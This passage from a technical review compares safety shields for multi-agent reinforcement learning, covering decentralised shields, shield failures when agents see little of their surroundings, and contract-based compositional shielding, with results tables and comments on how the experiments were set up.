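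In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) turn a central shield into one shield per agent. For each situation, their algorithm starts with one safe joint action. It then tries adding actions for each agent in turn, and keeps an addition only if every combination of the agents' permitted actions is safe and each agent can work out the shield's next internal state from what it observes. At the bridge, the algorithm might start with both robots waiting and then allow the first robot to enter, in which case it could not also allow the second to enter.

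Their theorem guarantees that the separate shields enforce every rule the central shield enforces, at every step and without communication. This guarantee is much stronger than the relative one for probabilistic shields, but it requires an accurate model of the environment's safety-relevant dynamics. To prevent collisions on a grid, the model has to describe how each joint action can change the agents' relative positions. It can leave out rewards and walls, so one shield worked on all four test maps.

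Melcer and colleagues used independent Q-learning and deep Q-networks, not PPO. The table shows three of their tasks. In the momentum tasks, two particles must swap sides without colliding or drifting too far apart. Violation counts are totals over 100 test episodes, averaged over seeds.

| Task | Return, shielded | Violations, shielded | Return, unshielded | Violations, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
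| ISR map, fixed starts | 89.9 | 0 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| Momentum, speeds visible, random starts | 94.6 | 0 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| Momentum, speeds hidden, random starts | 80.5 | 0 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

In the first two tasks, the shields removed the violations with little effect on return. The large gain in the third task arose because the shields could infer the hidden speeds from successive positions, whereas the agents had no memory. As with the cooperative shields, the unshielded baseline lacked information that the shielded agents could use.

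The guarantee depends on an accurate model, and Melcer and colleagues report that several of their drafts contained "subtle but serious bugs". The central shield also tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Before simplification, the shield for two agents in the momentum task had 170,348 states.

Shields can also fail when agents have limited observations. Yang and Yoshida count a shield failure whenever a local shield finds no action that is certain to be safe. Three randomly moving agents on a 4 × 4 grid had no collisions with either of Yang and Yoshida's shields. But when each agent saw only the neighbouring cells, the more permissive shield failed in 41.4% of runs. Doubling the observation radius reduced this to 2.2%. The conservative shield never failed, because it mostly kept the agents where they were, and all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

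### Contracts between shielded agents

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) tests independent PPO and 14 other algorithms on six cooperative tasks. Its shields rely on contracts. A contract is a set of promises, one per agent, that together imply the safety rule. At the bridge, for example, the second robot could promise never to enter, and the first could then cross freely.

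The method verifies a library of contracts before training. During training, it tries them for blocks of episodes and favours those with the highest recent team reward, so learning can change which contract applies but never weakens the safety rule. This addresses a weakness of the earlier decentralisation method. Adalat and colleagues use a game like the bridge to show that if each shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the partner does, both robots wait forever. The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues lets one robot enter, but chooses which one arbitrarily. If the reward is higher when the other robot enters, the shield excludes the best safe outcome.

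The experiments compare independent PPO with a version constrained using Lagrange multipliers, a version with ordinary shields, and a version with shields that use contracts. Where ordinary local shields were usable, contracts raised reward closer to that of a shielded central controller. On three of the six tasks, no ordinary local shield could enforce the chosen safety rule.

In one of these three, Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back. For the ordinary shielded agents, Adalat and colleagues used a substitute rule that kept the runner out of the doorways and the area beyond, so it could not reach the goal however well it learned. The contract made the other two agents stay on their plates, so the runner could pass. The search had certified only one contract for this task, so the agents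 had no others to choose from. The gap between ordinary and contract shields in Pressure Plate is largely due to their rules, as the scores in Centipede were.

With better tuning, the unshielded independent PPO baseline might also have earned more reward on the same tasks. All the PPO methods used three seeds and a million steps, and they split each batch of only 128 steps into four minibatches. Small batches and minibatch splitting had badly hurt MAPPO on StarCraft. The comparison between the shielded and unshielded versions is still fair because they shared these settings.
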